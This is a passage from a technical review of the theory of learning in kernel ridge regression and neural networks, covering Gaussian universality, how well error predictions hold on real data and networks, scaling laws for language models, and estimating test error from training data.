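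For a general target, the derivation of the average-error formula showed that each learned coefficient v̂ᵢ has mean Lᵢvᵢ and variance Lᵢ²E/n, and that different coefficients are uncorrelated. The variance is accurate only to leading order. For the coefficient of mode 1 in the example, Lᵢ²E/n is 0.00125, but the exact variance is twice that. The discrepancy makes little difference to a total over 200 coefficients.

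*Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) describes an equivalent problem that makes this variance easier to interpret. Instead of n examples, the learner receives one direct measurement of each target coefficient vᵢ, with Gaussian noise of variance E/n. Ridge regression with the effective ridge κ then multiplies each measurement by Lᵢ. The result has the same mean and variance as above, and the same test error as the original problem.

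The same principle supports replacing the numbers κᵢ, which depend on the training inputs, with a single constant when deriving the formula. Each κᵢ is the reciprocal of φᵀMφ, where φ lists the n values of mode i at the training inputs and the matrix M depends only on the other modes. If the values in φ are independent and extreme ones are rare, the *Hanson–Wright inequality* implies that the probability of φᵀMφ deviating from its mean falls exponentially with the size of the deviation. It falls fastest when the weights in M are spread over many directions. Cheng and Montanari base their proof on this inequality, applied to the feature vector of a single example.

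### Theorems for a single training set

A *deterministic equivalent* is a non-random formula that a random quantity matches up to a small proven error. Cheng and Montanari prove deterministic equivalents for both parts of the excess error in ridge regression. For given training inputs, the part from label noise has the equivalent σ²(E₀ − 1), and the part from imperfectly learned signal has the equivalent E₀Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ². These two equivalents and the noise in the test labels add up to the average-error formula.

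Their theorem allows infinitely many features. After rescaling to unit variance, the features must either be independent with rare extreme values or satisfy a related condition that permits some dependence. The target must also be very smooth, in the sense that Σvᵢ²/λᵢ² is finite, though they consider this requirement an artefact of the proof. In the simplest version, the eigenvalues fall as a power of their index, and the ridge uses up a share of the supply of learnability that is not close to 0 or 1. The relative errors of the formulas are then at most of order n^(−0.99) for the noise part and n^(−0.49) for the signal part, with a probability that rapidly approaches 1 as n grows. At 10,000 examples, these errors are about 0.01% and 1%, times unspecified constants.

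The prediction's errors are multiplicative, so it stays accurate even when the excess error shrinks towards zero. Earlier theorems of this kind had an additive error, which could be larger than the excess error, and they required n and the number of features d to be of similar size. Cheng and Montanari describe a statistician with 1,000 examples and 50 features, who would have to decide whether to treat 50 as fixed or as growing with n. Their result makes this decision unnecessary because it depends on the actual eigenvalues and n.

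The condition on the features excludes most kernels that people use. On a sphere, for example, the eigenmodes are polynomials, and those of high degree take extreme values too often to satisfy it. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) solves this by splitting the eigenmodes into two groups. The strong modes must satisfy a weaker version of the Hanson–Wright inequality. The weak modes may individually have heavy tails, but their combined contribution to the matrix of similarities between training inputs must be close to a multiple of the identity, so together they act as a ridge. The part of the target in the weak modes acts as noise. The target no longer has to be smooth, and in many cases the ridge can be zero. The theorem also accounts for the randomness of the label noise in the training set, whereas Cheng and Montanari average over it.

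With features like those of Cheng and Montanari and a fixed ridge, the relative error of the formula is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, it is of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

where ℓ is the whole number nearest to log n/log d. The first term is small when the examples far outnumber the polynomials of degree ℓ − 1, and the second when they are far fewer than those of degree ℓ + 1. The sum is never worse than about d^(−1/4).

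The theorem's error bound is loose. In 24 dimensions, d^(−1/4) is 0.45 before any constants are included. For the first kind of features, the bound also contains the factor 1/δ⁶, which is a million when the ridge is 0.1 and the largest eigenvalue is 1. Misiakiewicz and Saeed do not expect this factor to be necessary. Their simulations in 24 dimensions, with 50 runs at each of many sample sizes from 2 to 20,000, closely matched the formula, including its several peaks. The proof shows that the formula becomes exact for large problems, but the evidence that it is accurate at ordinary sizes comes mostly from simulation.

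They also prove that the training data alone reveal the test error of the run. *Generalised cross-validation* estimates it as

n × yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (trace of (K + δI)⁻¹)²,

where y lists the training labels and K is the table of similarities between the training inputs. Under the same assumptions, the ratio of this estimate to the actual test error is close to 1 with high probability, for all ridges from zero up to a limit at once. One can therefore choose a nearly optimal ridge without held-out data.

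### Replacing the features with Gaussian ones

The error these theorems predict depends on the features only through their covariance, so Gaussian features with the same covariance would give the same result. This is a form of Gaussian universality. Many analysts assume universality in settings that no such theorem covers, because powerful tools exist for solving problems with Gaussian features.

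*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims that researchers call "Gaussian universality". *Performance universality* means that the test error stays the same when Gaussian features replace the real ones. *Score universality* means that a trained model's output on a random new input has a Gaussian distribution. *Minimiser universality* means that the trained weights have a Gaussian distribution. Kernel regression requires only performance universality.

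Performance universality is easiest to obtain with squared loss, because the average of a squared difference depends only on means and covariances. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained linear models on 50 examples with 30 independent features, each clustered around two values. With squared loss, assuming Gaussian features gave the correct test error, although the trained models' outputs were not Gaussian. When the loss also included some absolute error, this assumption gave the wrong test error.

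They explain the failure by splitting the model's output into the output of the average model and a random part that comes from the particular training set. The random part is a sum of many small contributions and is approximately Gaussian, but the average model's output can have any distribution. Their analysis is not a full proof because it relies on a heuristic extension of Gordon's comparison theorem to non-Gaussian features.

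Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, list the settings in which universality has been proved. These include features with independent coordinates and random-feature models in which the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions grow in proportion. They also include some neural tangent models, Gaussian mixtures with random labels, and ridge regression with kernels or random features on a sphere.

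They then show that universality fails for random-feature models when the numbers of examples and features grow like d² instead of d. Their experiment used 1,250 examples with 50-dimensional inputs and compared two targets, a random polynomial in all the input directions and a polynomial in a single direction. The Gaussian model predicts the same error for both. Its predictions were right for the random polynomial with every combination of training and test loss, but for the single-direction target they were right only when squared loss was used for both training and testing.

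To see why in a simplified case, suppose the target is (g² − 1)/√2, where g is the input's coordinate along the special direction and has a standard Gaussian distribution. The target has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is positive only when g is above 1 or below −1, which happens 32% of the time. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive half the time. The trained model learns some of the target's skew. This difference affects the number of sign errors but not the squared error. Wen and colleagues correct the Gaussian model by keeping the special direction as it is and replacing only the rest, and they prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a large class of targets.

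Squared loss does not guarantee universality, as the earlier example of kernel regression on a circle shows. The error on the circle is a sum of contributions from the gaps between neighbouring training points, so for a smooth target it concentrates as the sample grows, but around a different value from the one the formula gives.

### Where the average misleads

Simon and colleagues expect the theory of learning they proposed in 2026 to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted settings. Some of these settings are simple enough to work out exactly.

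The gap between one trained model and the average is clearest with very small samples. With four equal modes and two examples, as in the first row of the table, every test error between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of 0.50 is exact but does not help to predict the error of a single run.

A larger sample can have the same problem if the number of examples is close to the number of features. For least squares with n examples and d Gaussian features, the excess error of a run is distributed like σ² times the ratio of a sum of d squared standard Gaussian numbers to an independent sum of n − d + 1 of them. With 100 features, 110 examples and σ² = 1, the denominator has only 11 terms, and the excess error has an average of 11.1 and a standard deviation of 6.2. With 101 examples, the denominator has only two terms and the average is infinite. Half of the runs then have an excess error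 below 72, but one in 20 exceeds 1,000 and one in 200 exceeds 10,000.

Whether the test error concentrates depends on the surplus of examples over features, not their ratio. With 10,000 features and 11,000 examples, the ratio is the same as with 100 and 110, but the excess error is 10.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.5. In least squares this surplus, n − d, equals n/E₀, which also tracks the spread in the table and rises from 1 in the first row to 500 in the last. For Gaussian features, then, n/E₀ should be large for the test error to concentrate, and E₀ must be close to 1 for the models to coincide. Cheng and Montanari's theorem for zero ridge reflects the same difficulty. It requires a lower limit on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance, which they prove only when d/n stays away from 1.

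When data are low-dimensional, the test error of one trained model can fail to concentrate around its average at any sample size. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied a Laplace kernel with one-dimensional inputs, where the label is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. With zero ridge and a wide kernel, the fitted function matches the label everywhere except between the two training points on either side of the boundary, where it is a straight line joining them. The test error therefore depends only on those two points' positions. If the inputs are spread evenly near the boundary, the average test error is 4/(3n), and the standard deviation is 89% of the average for every n.

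The formula can also predict the wrong rate here. Tomasini and colleagues prove that the error falls like 1/n when the density of inputs falls linearly to zero at the boundary, but the formula predicts n^(−4/3). A ridge well above the order of 1/n solves the problem for evenly spread inputs, because the fit then changes sign over a stretch that contains many training points. With a ridge of 1, a kernel width of 1 and 10,000 examples, that stretch contains roughly a hundred points. Without a ridge, the formula predicts the right rate only in the limit of infinite input dimension, according to a scaling argument that Tomasini and colleagues support with simulations.

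The kernel's smoothness also matters. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) tests a method that estimates a kernel's eigenmodes from simple statistics of the data. The method needs data of high effective dimension with the Laplace kernel, but it loses little accuracy with a smooth Gaussian kernel of width 3 when the effective dimension is low.

Heavy-tailed features cause a different failure. Suppose the target equals a feature that is zero for 999 inputs in 1,000 and 31.6 for the remaining one, so its mean square is 1, like that of a standard Gaussian feature. Regression without a ridge learns this target perfectly if the training set contains at least one non-zero instance, and learns nothing otherwise. With a Gaussian feature, any one example would be enough. With 1,000 examples of the heavy-tailed feature, the test error is 1 in 37% of runs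 and 0 in the others, so no run comes close to the average of 0.37.

More data would resolve this case. But a kernel may have ever rarer features, and if the target puts enough weight on them, the same problem will arise with some feature however large n is. Misiakiewicz and Saeed remark that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not concentrate at any sample size.

Near a sudden jump in a learning curve, the average error describes individual runs poorly. Take again the rules that output 1 when every variable in some subset of 1,000 yes/no variables is 1, and suppose the true rule always outputs 1. The learner keeps every variable that the examples have not ruled out. After five random examples, about 31 variables remain and nearly every run is wrong on almost all inputs. After 20 examples, nearly every run is perfect. After ten, 38% of training sets leave no variables and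 give a perfect rule, 37% leave one variable and give an error of 50%, and the rest give an error of at least 75%. The average error is 39%. A larger problem moves the jump but does not remove the spread around it, and with about a million variables the same percentages occur at 20 examples.

### Random starting weights

Neural networks have a further source of randomness, because their starting weights are random. Even an infinitely wide network, whose tangent kernel is fixed, starts by computing a random function f₀. Training with squared loss adds the kernel's fit to the difference between the target and f₀. Whatever part of f₀ the regression cannot remove stays in the trained network. In the average-error formula, the target coefficients vᵢ therefore become vᵢ − aᵢ, where aᵢ is the coefficient of f₀, and the average over starting weights adds

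E₀ × Σ(1 − Lᵢ)² × (variance of aᵢ)

to the test error.

Suppose f₀ has a power of 1, spread over the 200 equal modes, and there are 100 examples. The test error on a noise-free target of power 1 doubles from 0.50 to 1.00. Since f₀ is spread over many modes, networks with different starting weights have similar test errors, but their predictions differ even when they are trained on the same data. Averaging the outputs of ten such networks reduces the error to 0.55. Simon and colleagues remove the effect entirely in their experiments by keeping a copy of the network at its starting weights and subtracting its output from the trained network's.

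The kernel of a finite-width network is also random. With one hidden layer, it is an average with one term per hidden unit, so it concentrates like the other sums in this section. With 500 units, its values typically differ from the infinite-width limit by a few per cent.

Simon and colleagues tested how wide networks must be for the theory to hold by training four-hidden-layer networks on the eigenmodes of eight-bit strings. The kernel predictions remained informative down to a width of 50. They varied the training set and the starting weights together, so the effects of the two on the measured spread cannot be separated. The predictions also rely on the network staying close to its tangent kernel. The theorems of Cheng and Montanari and of Misiakiewicz and Saeed concern a fixed set of features, so they do not guarantee that the test error concentrates when a network learns its own features.

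## How well the predictions hold for real data and real networks

The average-error formula for kernel regression assumes Gaussian features, which no real data set has. It describes neural networks only while their internal features stay nearly fixed. Researchers have tested it on problems ranging from functions on a circle to photographs, and compared kernel predictions with the behaviour of networks that learn their own features.

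### Artificial functions, digits and photographs

Simon and colleagues tested the formula on regression with the neural tangent kernel and on finite networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. Some targets were eigenmodes of artificial domains (points on a circle, strings of bits and a sphere). Others were two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, for which they estimated the eigenvalues and target coefficients numerically from a large sample of training data. The predicted learnabilities and test errors agreed well with the measured ones in every case, for both kernels and networks. They repeated one experiment with widths from infinity down to 20 units, and agreement was good even for narrow networks.

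Learnability, λ/(λ + κ), depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalue λ to κ, so learnability plotted against that ratio should follow the same S-shaped curve for all modes of all tasks. Measured values fell on this curve for three artificial domains, with 8 and with 64 examples, in both kernel regression and trained networks.

The formula also reproduces an effect that Nakkiran and colleagues found in full-size networks in 2020. They found that after a fixed number of training steps, the size of the training set made little difference, unless the set was so small that the network had already fitted it perfectly. Kernel regression behaves in the same way, because stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a ridge δ, with n/δ as the training time. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. At a training time of 10,000, κ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with 1,000 examples and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ with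 10,000 examples, so ten times as much data hardly changes which modes the regression learns. At a training time of 100 million, κ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 examples and 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ with 10,000, so the size of the training set now determines what the regression can learn.

Simon and colleagues observed this pattern in kernel regression on MNIST. The regime changed at a training time of about 1/κ, as the formula predicts, with κ calculated for zero ridge. The curves resemble those of a ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, but only qualitatively, because Simon and colleagues did not calculate the network's own errors.

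Wei, Hu and Steinhardt tested an equivalent formula on larger problems in 2022. They computed kernels from ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and found that the formula matched the measured error of kernel regression very closely. This shows that the formula works for realistic kernels and images, but the ResNets themselves may have quite different errors after training.

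### Learning curves from the covariance of the data

These predictions require the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenmodes. For real data, researchers usually get them by computing the similarities between thousands of inputs and decomposing the resulting table numerically. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, ICLR 2026) replaces this step with an explicit formula. For images, the formula mainly uses the covariance of the inputs, which measures how much each pair of pixels varies together.

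The method covers kernels that stay the same when all inputs rotate together. These include the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. If all inputs have about the same length, such a kernel depends only on the dot product x·x′ and can be written as a power series:

K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + c₂(x·x′)²/2! + c₃(x·x′)³/3! + …

The principal components of the covariance are uncorrelated directions with variances γ₁, γ₂, … Let zᵢ be an input's coordinate along direction i, rescaled to have variance 1. The approximate eigenmodes are products of *Hermite polynomials* in these coordinates. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, and any two of them are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is c_ℓ times the product of the variances γᵢ, each raised to the degree of the polynomial in zᵢ.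 For example, z₁ has eigenvalue c₁γ₁, and z₁z₂ has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂.

These eigenvalues determine the order in which regression learns different functions of an image. With a Gaussian kernel of width 4, each c is 16 times smaller than the one before. Suppose the first direction has a variance of 0.4 and the thirtieth 0.0005. Relative to the constant mode, the eigenvalue is 0.025 for z₁, 0.0006 for the quadratic polynomial in z₁ and 0.00003 for z₃₀. The regression therefore needs fewer examples to learn a quadratic dependence on the first direction than to learn a linear dependence on the thirtieth.

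The formula is easiest to derive with a single input x that is Gaussian with variance γ. A Gaussian kernel of width σ has the features 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, all multiplied by e^(−x²/2σ²). If the kernel is much wider than the data, this factor is close to 1 and each feature is much smaller than the one before. The first eigenmode is then nearly constant, and the second is proportional to x, with an eigenvalue of about γ/σ². The third comes from x² but must be uncorrelated with the constant. Subtracting the mean of x² gives a multiple of x²/γ − 1, the quadratic Hermite polynomial, with an eigenvalue of about (γ/σ²)². The same procedure gives the higher degrees.

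Karkada and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, the approximation becomes exact in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel. They proved the same for kernels that depend only on the dot product, in the limit where each c is much smaller than the one before. The exact eigenvalues for a Gaussian kernel on Gaussian data are known, so we can check the approximation at finite widths. The table does this for a single input with variance 1.

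| Degree | Approximate eigenvalue, width 4 | Exact, width 4 | Approximate eigenvalue, width 1 | Exact, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | 0.0029 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.00023 | 0.00016 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

At width 4, the approximation is good for low degrees but overestimates the cubic eigenvalue by 40%. At width 1, it fails because it gives every degree the same eigenvalue.

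The average-error formula also needs the target's coefficients. For real labels, Karkada and colleagues estimated the coefficients of 30,000 polynomials from 80,000 labelled images. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and estimating each coefficient separately would count the shared part more than once. They therefore took the polynomials in order of increasing degree and removed each one's overlap with the earlier ones. The learning curves go up to about 10,000 training images, so the method uses more labels than the training runs it predicts, but the same coefficients can be reused for every kernel.

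The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. The tasks on CIFAR-5m, which contains over five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, included telling cars from ships and domesticated animals from wild ones. The tasks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, included telling even digits from odd ones and primes from composites.

They also predicted how many examples kernel regression needs to reduce the test error on a single polynomial to 0.5, half the error of always predicting zero. By the average-error formula, this happens at a learnability of about 0.29 if E₀ is close to 1. With a Laplace kernel on ImageNet-32 (ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels), the predicted and measured numbers of examples agreed for polynomials of degree one to four, including the constant factor. These numbers ranged from around ten to around 10,000. Such predictions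 must account for the data varying more in some directions than others. When Karkada and colleagues treated all directions of CIFAR-5m as equally variable, the predicted learning curves were clearly wrong.

### When the covariance is not enough

Karkada and colleagues found that the approximation needs three conditions. First, the coefficients c must fall quickly enough as the degree increases, which means that a Gaussian kernel must be wide compared with the data.

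Second, the inputs must have similar lengths, because the method treats every kernel as a function of the dot product alone. How similar the lengths are depends on the *effective dimension* *d*, the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/*d*) times its mean. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have an effective dimension of about 9, which would give a spread of 47% if they were Gaussian. The predictions still hold at this effective dimension for the Gaussian kernel, which is smooth, but the Laplace kernel, which has a kink where two inputs coincide, requires an effective dimension of about 20.

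Karkada and colleagues reached that value by making the variances of the image data more equal and scaling every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real tasks were inaccurate, so the successful Laplace results apply only to images processed this way. The kernel's approximate eigenvalues start to grow at high degrees, which is impossible for the true ones, so Karkada and colleagues stopped the series at a degree between five and ten.

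The third condition is that the data must be "Gaussian enough". The leading principal components of CIFAR-10 are close to Gaussian, those of SVHN and MNIST progressively less so, and those of a table of mushroom characteristics not at all. The approximation became less accurate in the same order. For the mushrooms, the predicted eigenvalues roughly followed the trend, but their values were wrong. The method thus works better on complicated images than on simple ones. There is no precise measure of "Gaussian enough", so a user can't be sure in advance that the method will work on a new data set.

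These assumptions about the inputs are in addition to the Gaussian universality assumption about the kernel's features. The final prediction is accurate only if the error from each assumption is small. Karkada and colleagues use experiments to show that these errors are small, and leave a proof for real images as an open problem.

### Networks that find the relevant directions

A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot focus on those that matter for the labels. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a quadratic function of one unknown direction. There are 5,049 quadratic modes, and by symmetry they all have the same learnability. The learnabilities sum to at most the number of examples, so with 500 examples each is at most 0.10, and the test error is at least 0.81. A network that learns the relevant direction then only has to learn a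 one-dimensional function.

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues asked why kernels come close to networks on some data sets. In their model, the target depends on a few directions, and the inputs may vary more along those directions than along the others. If the difference in variance is large enough, kernel methods need far fewer examples. The Hermite approximation gives the same result, since a direction with ten times the variance has a quadratic eigenvalue 100 times as large. Ghorbani and colleagues then added noise to the inputs of a real task, which makes the relevant directions stand out less. The kernel methods rapidly lost accuracy. The networks also became less accurate but stayed well ahead.

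The gap between a network's error and that of its tangent kernel can widen as the number of examples, n, grows. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared how fast the two errors fall with n. In realistic settings, the networks had significantly better exponents than kernels computed at the starting weights, both for infinite width and for the actual finite network. Suppose a network and a kernel have the same error at 1,000 examples, and the error then falls like n^(−0.5) for the network and n^(−0.25) for the kernel. At a million examples, the kernel's error is 5.6 times as large.

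Vyas and colleagues also computed kernels from networks that had first trained on a fixed number of examples, but these kernels did not catch up with the networks either. The tangent kernel kept changing through most of training, contrary to earlier work suggesting that it settles after a few passes through the data.

These findings are consistent with those of Simon and colleagues, whose networks of width 500 stayed close enough to the kernel regime on small tasks for the predictions to hold. But Lavie and colleagues write that practical networks often operate far from that regime. The effective kernel of such networks moves towards the target during training, which helps most when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task.

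### The order of learning

The kernel's eigenvalues predict which functions a network learns first, even when the network learns features. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, each on a single Hermite polynomial of Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images. Every step used 1,024 inputs, and training stopped when the error fell to 0.1. They measured training time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

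In the kernel regime, the error on a mode with eigenvalue λ falls as e^(−2λt), so it reaches 0.1 at a time of about 1.15/λ. The feature-learning networks also took longer on modes with smaller eigenvalues, but the time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), so a mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 10 times as long instead of 100. Varying the width, learning rate, batch size or data covariance did not change this relationship, and a shallower network took longer by the same factor for all modes. When Karkada and colleagues pushed the networks further into feature learning, the time was proportional to about λ^(−0.4), an exponent they do not consider fundamental.

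The exponent of −1/2 is an experimental result. A toy network with two weights in series, a and w, suggests where it may come from. The input x has variance λ, the target is x/√λ, and the network's output is awx. If both weights start at the same small value, their product u = aw grows at the rate 2u(√λ − λu). While u is small, this is exponential growth at the rate 2√λ, so the time needed to learn the target is proportional to 1/√λ, up to a logarithmic factor. With a single weight, the time would be proportional to 1/λ.

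The experiment measured training time with practically unlimited data, and each network learned only one polynomial. It does not give the test error of a feature-learning network after n examples, and no general equivalent of the average-error formula is known for such networks.

### Exact results for networks that learn features

In their 2026 paper on a theory of deep learning, Simon and colleagues review several kinds of small network that learn features but can still be solved exactly or almost exactly. Much of this work is from 2025 and 2026. Each solution depends on simplified data and a simplified network.

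Networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation are the easiest to explain. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum of the inputs, so the output is

Σⱼ(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = Σⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ.

The output is linear in the matrix S, so fitting S is a convex problem if there are at least as many hidden units as inputs. Penalising the squared weights penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of S, which favours matrices with only a few non-zero eigenvalues, and so functions of only a few directions. A fixed quadratic kernel penalises the sum of the squared entries of S, which does not favour such matrices. With 100 inputs, S has 5,050 free entries, but a target that depends on one direction involves only 100 unknown numbers. Recent work describes the course of training and the scaling laws of these networks, and gives their exact test error in the limit of large problems. It typically assumes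 Gaussian inputs and labels from a teacher network of the same quadratic form.

In *multi-index* models, the target can be any function of a few directions in the input space, and the inputs are again usually Gaussian. The simplest case is the perceptron with a teacher, where the error depends only on the angle between teacher and student. With ten hidden units and three target directions, the error depends on 85 such overlaps and the output weights, whatever the input dimension. Researchers can then track these few numbers through training instead of every weight. They have proved that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on such targets, and have calculated the exact error of Bayes-optimal learning. A learner has to know how the data were generated to reach that error, and ordinary training may do worse.

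Solvable models of attention describe how language models combine information from different tokens. Each token is a vector, and a learned matrix determines how strongly any two tokens affect each other, which leads to a matrix problem much like that of quadratic networks. These models typically have a single attention layer and use artificial token sequences, so they omit the many layers of a real language model and the structure of real text.

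Camilli and colleagues report that analyses of fully trained multi-layer networks are also becoming possible in certain limits. But no general framework connects these cases. Simon and colleagues list solvable models that are both deep and nonlinear as an open problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review of open problems, notes that the rigorous theory of scaling laws now extends to shallow networks that learn features but does not cover transformers, the architecture of most language models.

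### The scaling exponents of language models

No theory yet predicts the scaling exponents of large language models in advance, so researchers obtain them by training many models and fitting curves to the losses.

For kernel regression, the average-error formula gives the exponent with which error falls as the number of training examples n grows. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a) and the squared target coefficient is i^(−b), then without noise or a ridge κ falls like n^(−a), and the regression learns roughly the first n modes. The signal in the remaining modes is of order n^(−(b−1)), so the error falls at this rate as long as b − 1 is below 2a. This calculation does not apply to language models, because they learn their own features.

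Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest to a prediction for text. They assume that the amount of training data limits how far back a model can look for useful information. Correlations between two tokens weaken with the distance h between them, like h^(−β). With P training tokens, random sampling produces spurious correlations of order P^(−1/2), so a model can detect the real ones only up to a distance of order P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous h tokens, approaches its lowest value like h^(−γ). Combining these, they find that the loss in excess of its minimum falls like

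P^(−γ/(2β)).

If β were 1, for example, 100 times as much data would let the model use a context ten times as long. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. With this value, the tenfold longer context would reduce the excess loss by a factor of 2.1.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers of the GPT-2 and LLaMA types from scratch on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, and the measured exponents matched the predicted ones well. The formula has no parameters fitted to the learning curve, but γ has to be estimated from trained models because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Its value was consistent across architectures, so one sufficiently large training run may be enough to estimate it for each data set. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable context,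 which the researchers expect to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. It applies only when data, rather than model size or computation, limit performance.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a language model whose performance is limited by its size. The model predicts the next token from the current one alone and represents each token by a fixed random vector of limited width. Word frequencies in natural language fall as a power of a word's rank. Enoch and Dohmatob use the exponent of this power law, the vector width and the vocabulary size to derive how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible. Their result closely matched experiments on two collections of English text. Because the token vectors are never trained, the result shows how power-law scaling with model size can arise but doesn't predict the exponent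 for a trained transformer.

A different explanation makes the exponents nearly independent of the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of the architecture and training fix them, and propose

loss = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/(width) + c₃/(depth) + L₀,

where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and L₀ is the lowest possible loss. They attribute the exponent of 1/3 to *softmax*, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as the predictions become more certain. The width term comes from storing more concepts than there are dimensions, so that the concepts interfere with each other. The depth term comes from averaging the errors of layers that make similar corrections.

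Liu and Gore fitted this formula to published losses of several model families, fixing the exponents but not the coefficients, and found good agreement. When a model trains on one pass through fresh data, the amount of data is roughly proportional to τ, so the data exponent should also be 1/3. The original estimate for the Chinchilla models was 0.28, and a later fit to reconstructed losses gave 0.37. Both are near 1/3, but with 100 times as much data, the part of the loss that depends on data falls by a factor of 3.6 for the lower exponent and 5.5 for the higher. This uncertainty makes it hard to distinguish 1/3 from a nearby value. Liu and Gore's test was also retrospective, and they describe their view as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

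A direct test would be to train the same architecture on texts with different values of γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts a different exponent for each text, whereas Liu and Gore expect mainly the coefficients to change. Both may be right, since Cagnetta and colleagues study training limited by the amount of data, while Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits ordinary pretraining. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics*, fitted exponents appear to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture, which current theory only partly explains.

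If Liu and Gore are right, the constant factors matter most for improving language models. In their formula, with the best balance of data and model size, the reducible part of the loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the computation, so halving it takes 64 times as much computation. A change of architecture or data that halved the constant factor would achieve the same reduction with no extra computation.

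## What a forecast promises and what a guarantee promises

Researchers want different things from a theory of generalisation. For Chatterjee and Zielinski, the ultimate goal is a tight guarantee on the generalisation gap in practical problems, but they think this is out of reach for now. In the meantime, they expect a theory to explain memorisation and generalisation together, and to predict a gap that shrinks with more training data. Simon and colleagues, who prefer testable predictions to guarantees, hope that theory will reduce trial and error in engineering and help with regulation, which is difficult when nobody can clearly describe the technology. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) lists three roles for theory: guaranteeing the test error, guaranteeing the gap, and guiding the choice between classes of models.

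A bound requires only the training sample and a class or prior fixed in advance, whereas the average-error formula requires the kernel's eigenvalues and the target coefficients, which nobody knows for real data. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) therefore call it the "omniscient" estimate in *More Than a Toy*. They also found that eigenvalues computed from a sample of images approach the true ones slowly, so a trend measured at one sample size may be wrong. When Misiakiewicz and Saeed compared the formula with learning curves on MNIST, they estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 images to predict the error of training on at most 20,000. With that many labelled images, one could train the model and measure its error directly.

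### Estimating the test error from the training data

The unknown quantities cancel, which answers this objection. Jacot and colleagues use this in their *kernel alignment risk estimator*, which predicts the test error of kernel ridge regression from the training data alone. Let K be the table of similarities between the n training inputs, y the list of labels, δ the ridge and κ the effective ridge.

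1. The model's errors on the training examples are the entries of δ(K + δI)⁻¹y, so the training error is δ²yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y/n.
2. As noted earlier, the average test error is approximately (nκ/δ)² times the average training error, whatever the target.
3. The learnabilities add up to n − δ/κ. For a particular training set, their sum is the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, which equals n − δ × (trace of (K + δI)⁻¹). Equating the two gives κ ≈ 1/(trace of (K + δI)⁻¹).
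4. If both errors are close to their averages, substituting steps 1 and 3 into step 2 gives

test error ≈ n × yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (trace of (K + δI)⁻¹)².

This is the generalised cross-validation formula given earlier, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978 by a different route. They started from *leave-one-out* cross-validation, which trains n models, each without one example, and tests each model on the example it missed. The formula can also be written as

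test error ≈ training error / (1 − p/n)²,

where p is the sum of the learnabilities, a measure of how many parameters the model effectively uses.

For least squares with 100 features, p is 100. With 200 examples and a noise variance of 1, the average training error is 0.50, so the estimate is 0.50/0.25 = 2.00. The exact average test error is 2.01. In a single run, the estimate typically differs from that run's test error by about 0.35. A test on fresh data would need about 65 examples to be as precise.

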